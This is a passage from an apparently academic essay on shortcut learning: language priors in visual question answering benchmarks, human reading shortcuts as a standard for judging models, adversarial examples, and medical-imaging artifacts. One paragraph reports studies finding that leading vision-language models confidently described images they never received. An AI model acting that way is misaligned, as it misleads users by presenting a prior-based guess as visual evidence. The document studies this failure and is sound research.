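We can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a first guess should count. We multiply the odds before seeing the image by a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times as probable the image is under one answer as under the other. Suppose 95% of the bananas that people ask about are yellow and 5% are green, so the odds are 19 to 1 for yellow. Suppose also that a dark, blurry photograph in which the banana looks slightly green is twice as probable if the banana is green. The odds fall to 9.5 to 1, and "yellow" is still the better answer. If a sharp photograph is 1,000 times as probable for a green banana, the odds become 19 to 1,000, and the answer should be "green".

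The table gives the probability that the banana is green for this prior and two others.

| Bananas that are yellow | Blurry photograph | Sharp photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 98% |
| 50% | 67% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 97% | Over 99.9% |

The prior fills in for missing evidence in the blurry photograph, and the best answer depends on where the photograph comes from. "Green" is the best answer for the sharp photograph whichever prior is right. A model that calls that banana yellow is letting the prior override clear evidence, which is a fault whichever shifts we think count. VQA-CP doesn't separate the two cases, so it also penalizes a model that guesses "yellow" from a blurry photograph, even though the model had no information that the priors had changed.

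Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, show how to correct for such a change if we know about it. They assume that a given description produces the same kinds of image in training and testing, and that only the frequency of the descriptions differs. For a text *t* and an image *i*,

*P*_test(*t* | *i*) ∝ *P*_train(*t* | *i*) × *P*_test(*t*) / *P*_train(*t*).

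For the blurry banana, the odds of yellow are 9.5 to 1 with the training prior of 95% yellow, but 1 to 38 if the prior reverses to 5%. By Bayes' rule, someone who knew how VQA-CP was built would therefore be right to favor answers that were rare in training. Teney and colleagues object to using knowledge of how the benchmark was built because it is supposed to represent a situation in which nobody knows the new priors. Their objection would apply even if a method used that knowledge perfectly.

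A prior can also be correct and still spoil a test of vision. Lin and colleagues studied tasks in which a model picks the right caption for an image. In some benchmarks the wrong captions are scrambled sentences, such as "white a duck spreads its wings in while the water". A language model can reject these without the image because nobody writes that way. In other benchmarks the wrong captions are plausible. "People are cooking in a kitchen" is a more likely sentence than "people are posing in a kitchen", so the prior favors the wrong caption when the people are posing. Keeping the prior improves scores on the first kind of benchmark, but those scores reveal little about whether the model can see. Reducing the prior's influence often improves scores on the second kind, which is a much better test of vision.

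### Scoring rare and common answers separately

In *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* (2020), Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues object that VQA-CP's reversed priors don't resemble any real change in the world. Their benchmark, GQA-OOD, leaves the training data unchanged and reports accuracy separately for common and rare answers.

Whether an answer is rare depends on the question. "Red" is a common answer for the color of a rose and a rare one for a violet, so the team grouped questions by both their type and the objects they mention. They kept the groups with uneven answers, and called an answer rare if it occurred at most 1.2 times as often as the average answer in its group. For instance, if 100 questions about roses have the answers red (60), white (25), pink (10) and blue (5), the average is 25 and the limit is 30, so red is common and the other three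 are rare.

| Model | Rare answers | Common answers |
|---|---|---|
| Question-only network | 24.0% | 34.8% |
| BUTD, a standard model | 42.1% | 49.1% |
| BUTD with RUBi | 35.7% | 40.8% |
| BUTD with Learned-Mixin | 32.2% | 35.9% |
| LXMERT, pretrained on millions of image-question pairs | 49.8% | 57.7% |

RUBi and Learned-Mixin, two methods for reducing reliance on priors, had both done well on VQA-CP. When Kervadec and colleagues tested them, both made the standard model worse on rare answers as well as common ones. Their version of Learned-Mixin differed slightly from the one with the best VQA-CP score, but the result fits the other two critiques and suggests that reducing a model's reliance on priors does not by itself help it recognize rare answers.

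The team also trained a model that received a correct list of the objects in each image instead of the image. Its accuracy hardly depended on how rare the answer was. This suggests that much of the gap in the other models comes from poor vision, and priors should have the most influence when vision is poor. An accuracy gap between rare and common answers is therefore not enough to show that a model misuses priors. Kervadec and colleagues count a wrong, common answer to a question with a rare answer as a sign of bias, but that would include calling the blurry green banana yellow.

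Teney and colleagues would keep VQA-CP but change how people use it. They recommend testing the same trained model on both the reversed test set and held-out training questions. They would also focus on questions whose answers are neither numbers nor yes or no, because these are much harder to guess correctly. If a method is supposed to work by penalizing something, its gains should grow with the strength of the penalty. Small gains should recur across several training runs. For new benchmarks, they suggest several kinds and sizes of shift, so that no single trick works on all of them. GQA-OOD adds a validation set with rare answers, which lets developers choose settings without using the test set.

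### Withholding the image

Today's vision-language models have priors learned from vast amounts of text, in addition to any they learn from a benchmark. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks and gave the questions to GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy. This ratio overstates the role of priors because it includes lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks has only yes/no questions, so a model that normally scores 75% would keep two thirds of its accuracy by guessing at random.

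They also trained a small language model on questions and answers about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it did better than every leading vision-language model they tested and beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average. Guessing can't explain this result, so the model must have learned patterns in the questions and answer options. A high score on that benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a model can read an X-ray.

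Asadi and colleagues propose deleting every question that any of the compared models can answer without the image. This removed about three quarters of three benchmarks. Some of the deleted questions were probably sound, because if three models guess at random among five options, at least one will be right about 49% of the time.

The surviving questions have a different problem. The model got every one of them wrong without the image, so it gets them wrong again whenever it sticks to the same answer. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark with five options per question, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4% after filtering, which is below chance. As on VQA-CP, a model could score higher by avoiding the answer it would give without the image. The researchers warn against treating the new scores as absolute and recommend them only for comparing the models that took part in the filtering.

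Other questions do require the image. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested six smaller open models on 540 images from existing benchmarks. On the original questions, the models scored 40–69% with the images and 5–9% without them. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a model without the images passed only 4 of 522 tasks on all three attempts, although it passed 67 at least once. The score a model can reach from priors therefore varies greatly between benchmarks, so developers have to measure it for each one.

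Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain why training may do little to discourage a model from ignoring images. Models usually learn by minimizing *cross-entropy*, a penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability. The best model that ignores the image has an average penalty that exceeds the lowest possible one by

*I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*) = *H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*).

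Here *H*(*A* | *Q*) is the uncertainty about the answer *A* given the question *Q*, and *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the image *V*. When "yes" and "no" are equally likely, the image can reduce the uncertainty by up to 1 bit. For the clock questions, where "yes" is right 98% of the time, it can reduce it by at most 0.14 bits.

Training also rarely includes questions with a missing or unrelated image, so models have little chance to learn how to respond to one. Asadi and colleagues found that more than 60% of the time, leading models confidently described images they had never received. A guess based on a prior may well be right, but it misleads the user if the model presents it as based on the image.

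Ahmed and colleagues trained models to decline to answer when the image was blank or unrelated. Across 15 training configurations, the share of such images that the models treated as real evidence fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. However, the training also made models decline some questions with the correct image. For one model, this happened 3.5% to 25% of the time, depending on the training run.

A model that can answer correctly without an image may still use the image when it has one. For example, it might answer "yellow" when asked the color of a banana it can't see, but check the picture when one is provided. Long, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding*, tried to detect such use by comparing a model's internal states with and without the image. In each of the ten models they studied, the states began to diverge at a particular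 layer, and they diverged more on questions where the image changed the answer. On a benchmark whose questions require the image, larger divergence after that layer was associated with more correct answers.

### Images that contradict the prior

A more direct test is to show a model something clear but unusual. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) has models count the legs in pictures of 91 familiar animals with an extra leg. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025) pairs each question with one image that fits the expected answer and two that don't. People got nearly all of these right, while GPT-4o scored about 66%.

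Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, criticize such tests for assuming that all models expect the same answers. They asked each of 24 models a question without its image, to find that model's prior. They then added the image and measured how often the model kept its first answer when the image showed it was wrong. In one picture, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum that comes to 114. The question asks what the boy wrote, and most of the models they tried said 114.

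The benchmark has 4,500 images of scenes that are rare but possible, and reviewers checked that each image clearly supports one answer, so the models are like someone looking at the sharp photograph of a green banana. GPT-5.5 kept its wrong first answer in 26.0% of cases, Gemini 3 Flash in 28.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 30.4%. Each question had only four options, so a model that misread an image would sometimes pick its first answer again by chance, but this is unlikely to explain rates this high in models that answered most questions correctly.

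Larger models mostly resisted their priors better in the overall results of Ma and colleagues, who nonetheless say that larger models are no better at this. The rate fell from 51.5% to 30.0% between the smallest and largest versions of InternVL3.5, and from 63.2% to 37.0% for Qwen2.5-VL. In another family, it stopped falling between the two largest versions. Asking one model to reason step by step raised its rate from 42.7% to 47.7%. Training the same model on written descriptions of unusual but real situations lowered it to 35.1%.

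Other researchers have asked whether models give an image less weight when it is unclear, as Bayes' rule recommends. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) compares models with an ideal observer that estimates a quantity from a text and an image. If the errors of the two sources are independent, with variances *σ*²_text and *σ*²_image, the ideal weight for the text is

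*w*_text = (1/*σ*²_text) / (1/*σ*²_text + 1/*σ*²_image).

If the text has a variance of 4 and the image a variance of 1, the text should get 20% of the weight. If blurring raises the image's variance to 16, the text should get 80%.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) tested six models this way, and all gave the image more weight when the ideal observer would. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) extends the comparison to choices between two answers, where the log odds are the sum of the evidence from the text, the evidence from the image, and the prior.

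These experiments mostly set an image against a written description, which is also evidence about the case at hand. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* also set images against the models' priors. The Bayesian prediction for that comparison failed a calibration check, so the experiment couldn't establish how far the models' reliance on their priors was from the ideal.

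## Human reading shortcuts as a standard for judging models

Researchers more often compare models with people than with an ideal observer. By the human standard, a cue is legitimate if a person would use it for the same task and spurious otherwise. Bell and Wang found this reasoning in criticism of networks that recognize objects by texture. Given a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin, such a network labels it "elephant", while people still see a cat. Geirhos and colleagues object that a rule based on texture alone does not capture object recognition "as it is understood for human vision".

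The view is attractive because people usually supply the labels, and it seems natural to want a model to reach those labels as people do. Human-like errors are also easier to foresee. An editor who knows that readers stumble over double negatives can watch for the same mistake in a model's work, but nobody has similar intuitions about a model that relies on the camera angle.

The first reason is weaker than it looks because labels record people's answers but not how they reached them, and people use shortcuts too.

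### Who bit whom

In *The misinterpretation of noncanonical sentences*, Ferreira (2003) played sentences to English speakers and asked them to name either the one who acted or the one acted on. *Online representations of non-canonical sentences are more than good-enough*, by Cutter, Paterson and Filik, summarizes the results of the three experiments. Listeners were right about 96% of the time when the actor came first, even in implausible sentences such as "The man bit the dog". When the order was reversed, they were right about 86% of the time for plausible sentences, such as "The man was bitten by the dog", and about 72% for implausible ones, such as "The dog was bitten by the man". When listeners got the last kind wrong, they said the dog did the biting.

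Ferreira proposed that listeners use two quick rules alongside grammar. One is to take the first noun as the actor, and the other is to prefer the meaning that fits what usually happens in the world. Both rules work for most English sentences but fail on sentences chosen to violate them, much like a model's shortcuts. One model error that HANS tests for is inferring "The doctor paid the actor" from "The doctor was paid by the actor", which is the same answer the first-noun rule gives. *Effects of Plausibility on Structural Priming* (Christianson, Luke and Ferreira, 2010) replicated the finding with more sentences of this kind, such as "The angler was caught by the fish".

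### Did Anna dress the baby?

A *garden-path sentence* begins in a way that leads readers to a wrong analysis. In "While Bill hunted the deer ran into the woods", most readers first think Bill hunted the deer, and have to revise this when they reach "ran". Psychologists had generally assumed that readers either repair the sentence completely or fail to understand it.

Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001), in *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger*, tested this by asking "Did Bill hunt the deer?", to which the correct answer was "no". In one experiment, 36 students read each sentence at their own pace and answered wrongly 28.6% of the time. The error rate rose to 43.7% when the sentence said "the deer that was brown and graceful", which prolonged the misreading. It fell to 10.7% when the short version said that Bill hunted a pheasant and the deer ran. The students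 were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

In another experiment, students correctly answered about 90% of questions like "Did the deer run into the woods?" They had therefore revised part of their reading and understood that the deer ran, but they often still thought someone was hunting it.

Some wrong answers may be reasonable guesses. If a man is hunting and the sentence mentions a deer, he may well be hunting that deer. To separate guessing from misreading, Christianson and colleagues used verbs such as "dress". "Anna dressed", with no object, means Anna dressed herself, so the grammar gives readers no reason to guess that she dressed someone else. They also reversed the clauses, which removes the garden path.

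| Sentence and question | "Yes" answers, garden-path order | "Yes" answers, reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| While Susan wrote the letter that was long and eloquent fell off the table. / Did Susan write the letter? | 75.0% | 49.0% |
| While Anna dressed the baby that was small and cute spit up on the bed. / Did Anna dress the baby? | 65.6% | 12.5% |

Each row gives the average for 12 sentences of its type. About half the answers to the reversed sentences in the top row were "yes", probably because the students guessed from context. Such guesses were rare in the bottom row, so most of the 65.6% must come from the first, mistaken analysis. Only 16 students took part, but the difference is large and held across the sentences.

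Christianson and colleagues conclude that readers often stop at an interpretation they find "good enough". Cutter and colleagues describe a later version of the theory, in which quick rules and full grammatical analysis start together. The rules finish first and can have too much influence on the resulting interpretation.

### Rational corrections and faulty memory

Another theory holds that some of these readings are good inferences rather than lazy ones. Speakers slip, writers drop words and listeners mishear, so a listener should ask what the speaker probably meant. *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia* writes this *noisy-channel* account as

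*P*(*S*ᵢ | *S*ₚ) ∝ *P*(*S*ₚ | *S*ᵢ) × *P*(*S*ᵢ),

where *S*ᵢ is the sentence the speaker intended and *S*ₚ is the one the listener perceived. The last term is how likely anyone is to say such a thing, and the term before it is how likely the intended sentence is to turn into the perceived one.

A listener who hears "The mother gave the candle the daughter" can take it literally or assume that the speaker dropped a "to". Suppose that speakers are 1,000 times as likely to mean that the daughter received the candle as the reverse, and that they drop "to" once in 200 sentences. The odds are then 1,000/200, or 5 to 1, that the speaker dropped it. To turn "The girl kicked the ball" into "The girl was kicked by the ball", a speaker would have to add both "was" and "by". If each addition also happens once in 200 sentences, both happen together once in 40,000, and with the same 1,000 to 1 preference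 for the plausible meaning, the odds are 40 to 1 against a slip. These numbers are invented, but they show why a rational listener would correct the first sentence and take the second literally.

*Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* reports that people do often take the sentence about the candle to mean that the daughter received it. When Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013) tested the noisy-channel account, they also asked about sentences like the one with the ball. In their three experiments, people misread implausible passives only 1.8 to 4.1 percentage points more often than implausible actives. The account predicts this small difference, but Ferreira found a much larger one. The account also doesn't explain why Ferreira's listeners misunderstood about 14% of sentences like "The man was bitten by the dog", where the literal meaning is already the likely one.

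Markus Bader and Michael Meng argued in 2018 that people correctly understand passives such as "The dog was bitten by the man" and mix up who bit whom afterward, when a question makes them search their memory of the sentence. They asked people to judge quickly whether sentences were plausible. Anyone who thought the dog did the biting should have called this sentence plausible, but people were highly accurate.

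Cutter and colleagues measured reading times instead of asking readers who did what. They had 120 adults read "It was the king that was executed by the peasant", followed by "Afterwards, the king rode back to his castle". A reader who thought the king had killed the peasant would find nothing strange in the second sentence. Reading times showed no sign of such misunderstandings in younger or older adults. Burnsky and Staub, in *Cloze completions reveal misinterpretation of noncanonical sentences*, reach the opposite conclusion from experiments in which people completed sentences, so the dispute remains open.

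This issue matters for the human-based view even while it is unsettled, because the human error rate on implausible passives depends on the task. The rate is about 28% with Ferreira's question. With a simpler question, it is slightly above the rate for actives, and when people judge plausibility, it is very low. A developer who wants a model to read as people do has to choose which of these results to match. Matching the 28% rate might mean copying a limit of human memory.

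### When belief beats logic

People's beliefs also affect how they judge arguments. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, asked students whether a conclusion followed from two premises. In one argument, the premises are that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive, and the conclusion is that some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because both premises could be true even if every addictive thing were a cigarette. In another, the premises are that no nutritional things are inexpensive and that some vitamin tablets are inexpensive, and the conclusion is that some vitamin tablets are not nutritional. This argument is valid, though most people would doubt its conclusion.

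| | Students who accepted a believable conclusion | Students who accepted an unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid argument** | 89% | 56% |
| **Invalid argument** | 71% | 10% |

The students accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions more often than valid arguments with unbelievable ones. Psychologists call this *belief bias*. The habit is useful outside the laboratory, since an argument with a false conclusion must have a false premise or a faulty step. But the students only had to check the steps, and for that task the truth of the conclusion is a spurious cue.

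### Models that make the same mistakes

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave people and language models syllogisms, simple inferences and a card puzzle about testing a rule. Both groups were more accurate when the content of a problem supported the logical answer. But on the card puzzle, large models did much better than people and made different errors.

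*When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) gave people and models the same questions about garden-path sentences. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, got 78% right. Stronger models resembled people more closely, and two other tasks without comprehension questions gave similar results.

A follow-up, *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025), covered seven kinds of difficult sentence. GPT-5 scored 93.7% on those without a garden path and 46.8% on those with one. For each kind, the researchers also compared the difficult sentences with easier versions. People and most models did worse on the difficult ones. The exceptions were models so weak that they did badly on both versions and models so strong that they did well on both.

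As a model gets better at the task, it can therefore become more human-like at first and then less so, once it stops making the mistake people make. Nobody testing comprehension would count that later change against it.

### Typical readers, careful readers and the rules of the task

"What a person would do" can mean what people typically do, or what they do with care and time. Neither is necessarily what the task requires. The first two can differ widely, as they did on HANS. McCoy and colleagues gave part of it to 95 crowdworkers, who averaged 76%, and to three linguists who had not seen the test before, who averaged 97%. GPT-4o's 82% is better than typical human performance but well below careful performance. The linguists also had training that most careful readers lack, so their score may overstate what a careful person would achieve.

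A model and a person can also get the same average score by different methods. If nearly all of a model's errors were false claims of entailment, as BERT's were, it would not be reading like a crowdworker even if it scored 76% overall.

HANS includes garden-path sentences, such as "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived", paired with "The actors presented the doctors". Suppose a model makes the equivalent mistake with Anna and the baby. Its answer is not unusual by the standard of typical readers, since most of the students' answers were the same. It is still an error by the standard of careful readers, because anyone who rereads the sentence will notice that the baby is the one who spit up and that "dressed" has no object. It is also an error under the rules of natural language inference, whether inference is defined strictly or by what a typical reader would be justified in inferring.

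The standards don't always line up this way:

| What the model concludes | Typical readers | Careful readers | What the task requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna dressed the baby | Usually agree | Should disagree | An error in any test of inference |
| Bill hunted the deer | Often agree | May call it a likely guess | An error in strict logic, but reasonable when guessing what happened |
| The daughter received the candle | Often agree | Probably agree, assuming a missing "to" | An error if the words must be taken literally, but correct when working out what the writer meant |
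| Some addictive things are not cigarettes | Usually agree that it follows | Should say it is true but doesn't follow | An error in a test of validity |

In the third row, a careful reader and a strict grader disagree, and the reader seems right if the sentence comes from a hurried email. In the other rows, the fact that people often agree with the model explains its error but doesn't excuse it. Typical human behavior is therefore a poor standard for most benchmarks. Careful human judgment is better, but usually because care helps people meet the requirements of the task, so the main standard is the requirements themselves.

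### Comparing people and machines fairly

A developer who accepts human performance as the standard can still misjudge how far a model falls short of it. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows linguists' distinction between what a system knows (*competence*) and what it does on a given occasion (*performance*). An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Infants drop their toys as if they didn't expect them to fall, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float, which suggests that they do expect objects to fall.

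Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or adapting the task to each. An example of the second approach involves some networks that confidently label meaningless patterns as familiar objects. People would describe one such pattern as gray bars on a swirling background, while a network, which can only choose from a fixed list of labels, labels it a crossword puzzle. When researchers made people choose from labels on that list, the people agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.

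Networks' preference for texture over shape also depends at least partly on their training data. When researchers trained networks on pictures whose textures had been scrambled between categories, so that only shape identified the object, the networks learned to use shape. BERT's perfect score on HANS after extra training is similar evidence that a model can be capable of using a better rule and still not use it.

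Language tests can be unfair in simpler ways. Lampinen (2024), in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?*, revisits a finding that models handle nested clauses less reliably than people. The people had received instructions and considerable training, but the models had not. Given a short prompt with a few examples, large models did better than the people had. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites other work in which the incidental demands of a test hid what models could do.

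A fair comparison can also confirm a difference between people and models. Firestone gives the example of networks that could tell whether one shape was inside another but not whether two shapes were the same, a judgment people find trivial. Neither human eyesight nor a restricted choice of answers explains the gap. Some researchers concluded that networks need feedback connections for such tasks, but *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) reports that these might not be necessary.

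How much these arguments matter depends on the claim. Evidence of hidden competence is a good reply to a critic who says that a model can't interpret passives. But if the complaint is that the model relies on word overlap in actual use, the relevant evidence is its performance, and a model that could use grammar but seldom does is still taking a shortcut.

The human side of the comparison also needs scrutiny. In 2013 the philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring other minds against an inflated picture of human ability. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that critics have examined machines' performance skeptically but given little thought to how they select and score the human performance they compare it with. Many of the students at Michigan State University also thought Anna dressed the baby, so someone who says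 a model doesn't understand English because it makes that mistake would have to say the same about them.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias and the possibility of artificial cognition*, describe two ways of underrating models. One is to overlook incidental obstacles, as in the test of nested clauses. The other, which they call "mechanistic chauvinism", is to dismiss a method as not real competence because people don't use it. This second criticism directly challenges the human-based view. A program that checks syllogisms by converting them to algebra never wrongly accepts the argument about cigarettes, and the fact that few people would use its cues is no reason to call its method a shortcut.

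### Which people, and for what purpose

Bell and Wang add that there may be no single human way of seeing to copy. Most psychology experiments use participants from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, and many of those participants are college-aged women. Some well-known findings about visual perception differ substantially in other societies. Bell and Wang accept that some habits of perception could still be universal, but this variation makes them hard to identify.

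Christianson and colleagues tested native English speakers at one American university. The first-noun rule suits English because the actor usually comes first, so readers of a language with freer word order may rely on it less.

Bell and Wang also point out that some researchers want a model to work like a person internally, not just give the same answers. A digital machine can't literally work like a brain, so the likeness has to be more abstract, such as in the mental steps involved. Psychologists don't yet agree on what those steps are, even for a seven-word sentence, because they dispute whether people misread passives or misremember them.

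These objections count against human-likeness as a general test of whether a cue is spurious, but they are much weaker when the construct is a human ability or habit. Suppose a publisher uses a model to predict which sentences in a medicine leaflet patients will misunderstand. The model should then respond to the first noun, a missing comma and the plausibility of a reading, because patients do. A model that read every sentence correctly would not identify the ones that confuse patients. The publisher would still have to decide which patients the model should resemble and how carefully to assume they read. If a pharmacy used the same model to answer questions about the leaflet, those errors would be faults.

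## Predictive features that people cannot see

It seems too quick to treat a cue as spurious just because people can't perceive it, as the human standard does. Some animals have four kinds of color receptor and can see real differences between feathers that look identical to most people. A network that predicts well from a pattern nobody has noticed may also have detected something real, but a high test score doesn't rule out a flaw in the data, such as a difference between two hospitals' scanners.

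### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

Tiny changes to a photograph can make a network mislabel it, even if people can't tell the changed picture from the original. Researchers call such pictures *adversarial examples*. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that networks are vulnerable to them because they use faint patterns that really do predict the label. Many researchers had regarded adversarial examples as oddities caused by limited training data or by the huge number of possible images.

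In their definitions, the label *y* is +1 or −1, and a feature *f* turns an image *x* into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The feature is *useful* if it correlates with the label:

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ *ρ* for some *ρ* > 0,

where E is the average over all images. It is *robustly useful* if it still points to the right label after an adversary has made the most harmful permitted change *δ* to each image:

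E[min over *δ* of *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*)] ≥ *γ* for some *γ* > 0.

A useful feature is *non-robust* if this second average is below zero.

An invented example shows how a change too small to see can have this effect. Suppose a feature adds up 2,500 pixel values that vary independently, so the sum has a standard deviation 50 times that of one pixel. An adversary shifts every pixel by 2% of its standard deviation in the harmful direction. The shifts add up to 2,500 × 0.02 = 50 pixel standard deviations, which is one standard deviation of the feature. If the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) was 0.5, it is now −0.5, so the feature indicates the wrong label on average. The same shifts would hardly affect a feature such as the shape of an animal's ears.

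To test whether such features are enough for classification, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, then relabeled the image with that class. An image of a dog might be labeled "cat", though people would still see a dog. They trained a new network on only these altered images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labeled ones.

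| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small pictures, ten classes) | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, same new label for the whole class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

With random labels, ears and tails carried almost no information about the label. In the bottom row they were misleading. If every dog in training is labeled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call the dogs in the test set cats. The network still did better than the 10% accuracy that guessing would give on CIFAR-10, so it must have learned something from the alterations that also holds in ordinary photographs.

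The team then trained networks of five designs on images relabeled by a fixed rule. The designs that learned more from these images were also more easily fooled by pictures altered to fool the original network. We would expect this if different networks rely on similar faint patterns.

### Whether the patterns are real

Even if the new network merely copied the old one, as some object, the changes that people can't see must have carried useful information. The old network had learned from correct labels, and its knowledge determined how the researchers altered each image, but that knowledge could reach the new network only through those changes. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Discussion and Author Responses* that other researchers replicated and extended the experiments. Much of the dispute is about what the results mean.

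The result doesn't cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues mention that Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that can't teach a new network to classify ordinary images, so at least some errors have other causes. They also cite Gabriel Goh's finding that a little visible information leaks into the images with random labels, enough to explain a small part of the accuracy. Goh also noticed that the formal definition allows contrived features that combine a useful visible property with a useless fragile one, rather like Goodman's "grue". Ilyas and colleagues reply that a network trained on such combinations would not have done well on the ordinary test images.

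Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that a feature can be useful for classification without being meaningful, much like the photographer's signature on the waterbird pictures. They propose that a real feature should help under several kinds of training. They used ordinary training with labels and three methods without labels, in which a network learns to match two altered copies of a picture, fill in missing patches, or remove added noise. They then trained a simple classifier on what each network had learned.

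Li and colleagues measured a feature's usefulness by dividing the accuracy of a network trained on images with only that kind of feature by the accuracy of one trained on normal images. In the original study, which used only ordinary training, robust features scored 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and non-robust features scored 0.82. The lowest scores across the four training methods were 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust features. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training.

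The large difference suggests that the faint patterns are unlike ears and tails. But representing a faint pattern does little to help a network fill in missing patches, even if the pattern predicts the label perfectly. A network trained to reconstruct pictures of banknotes might not represent a faint watermark, though the watermark is excellent evidence that a note is genuine. So a pattern's failure under the other methods doesn't prove that it is only an accident of training.

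Li and colleagues also question how robust the robust features are. Ilyas and colleagues had altered images to keep only the features used by an attack-resistant network, and ordinary training on these images produced a fairly resistant network. Li and colleagues tested this result with a stronger attack and found much less resistance. When they trained a network to match altered copies of similar images, the resulting classifier got only 0.23% of attacked images right.

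On the generalization view, whether non-robust features count as shortcuts or evidence depends on whether the conditions that matter include adversaries. The features work on new photographs of the usual kind, so someone sorting holiday pictures has little reason to reject them. A bank that checks faces at a cash machine has reason to reject them, because a thief may alter the image on purpose. Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a "human phenomenon" because people decide which changes to an image are too small to matter.

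### Patterns that come from the instrument

So far, patterns have been treated as either real or meaningless. Some philosophers of science raise a third possibility, that some of these patterns may be *artifacts* in a broader sense than annotation artifacts. Such an artifact is a systematic, repeatable pattern that arises when an instrument or a method of analysis interacts with the world. It can contain accurate information and still mislead anyone who doesn't know where it comes from.

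The Doppler effect is an example. When a train passes at 30 meters per second while sounding a 400 Hz horn, a person beside the track hears about 438 Hz as the train approaches and 368 Hz as it leaves. Someone who understands the effect can work out the train's speed from the two pitches, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the horn changed its note. Weather forecasters also use Doppler shifts to measure how fast something is approaching.

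Another example, closer to what a network does, is the way engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. Where the signal jumps, the sum overshoots, and adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower without removing it. The overshoot shows accurately when the jump happened but gives the wrong height. In a heart recording, it could help someone time the beats but mislead someone who needs the voltage to set a pacemaker.

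Whether to use an artifact therefore depends on the purpose, as the construct view implies, and on whether we know its cause. If we don't know the cause, we can analyze the same data with several methods and see whether the pattern recurs, as sociologists do when they can't fully trust any one survey method. The comparison by Li and colleagues is effectively a test of this kind. The non-robust features did badly, which makes it more likely that they are artifacts of ordinary training, though an artifact can still be useful for prediction.

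### Sex, race and beer

In medicine, a pattern nobody has noticed could be a new sign of disease, so researchers have a strong reason to find out what it is. Three studies with surprising results are useful to compare.

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. The networks could tell men from women, among other things. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists generally believe is almost impossible to tell from an X-ray. To demonstrate how things can go wrong, a team at Dartmouth Health trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, as Witherspoon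 (2025) recounts in *Beer, beans, and medicine*.

| Prediction | Images | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Retinal photographs from UK Biobank, a British research project, and EyePACS, an American screening service | 0.97 |
| Self-reported race | Chest X-rays from three collections, each with 53,000 to 91,000 patients | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| Avoids beer | More than 25,000 knee X-rays from 4,789 patients at five clinics | 0.73 |
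| Avoids refried beans | The same knee X-rays | 0.63 |

The beer result is the weakest of the three main results, but we can't use accuracy to tell discoveries from flaws. *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024) reports that the same team's network identified with over 95% accuracy which clinic had taken a knee X-ray, although the clinic's identity gives no information about the knee itself.

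### Trying other hospitals and machines

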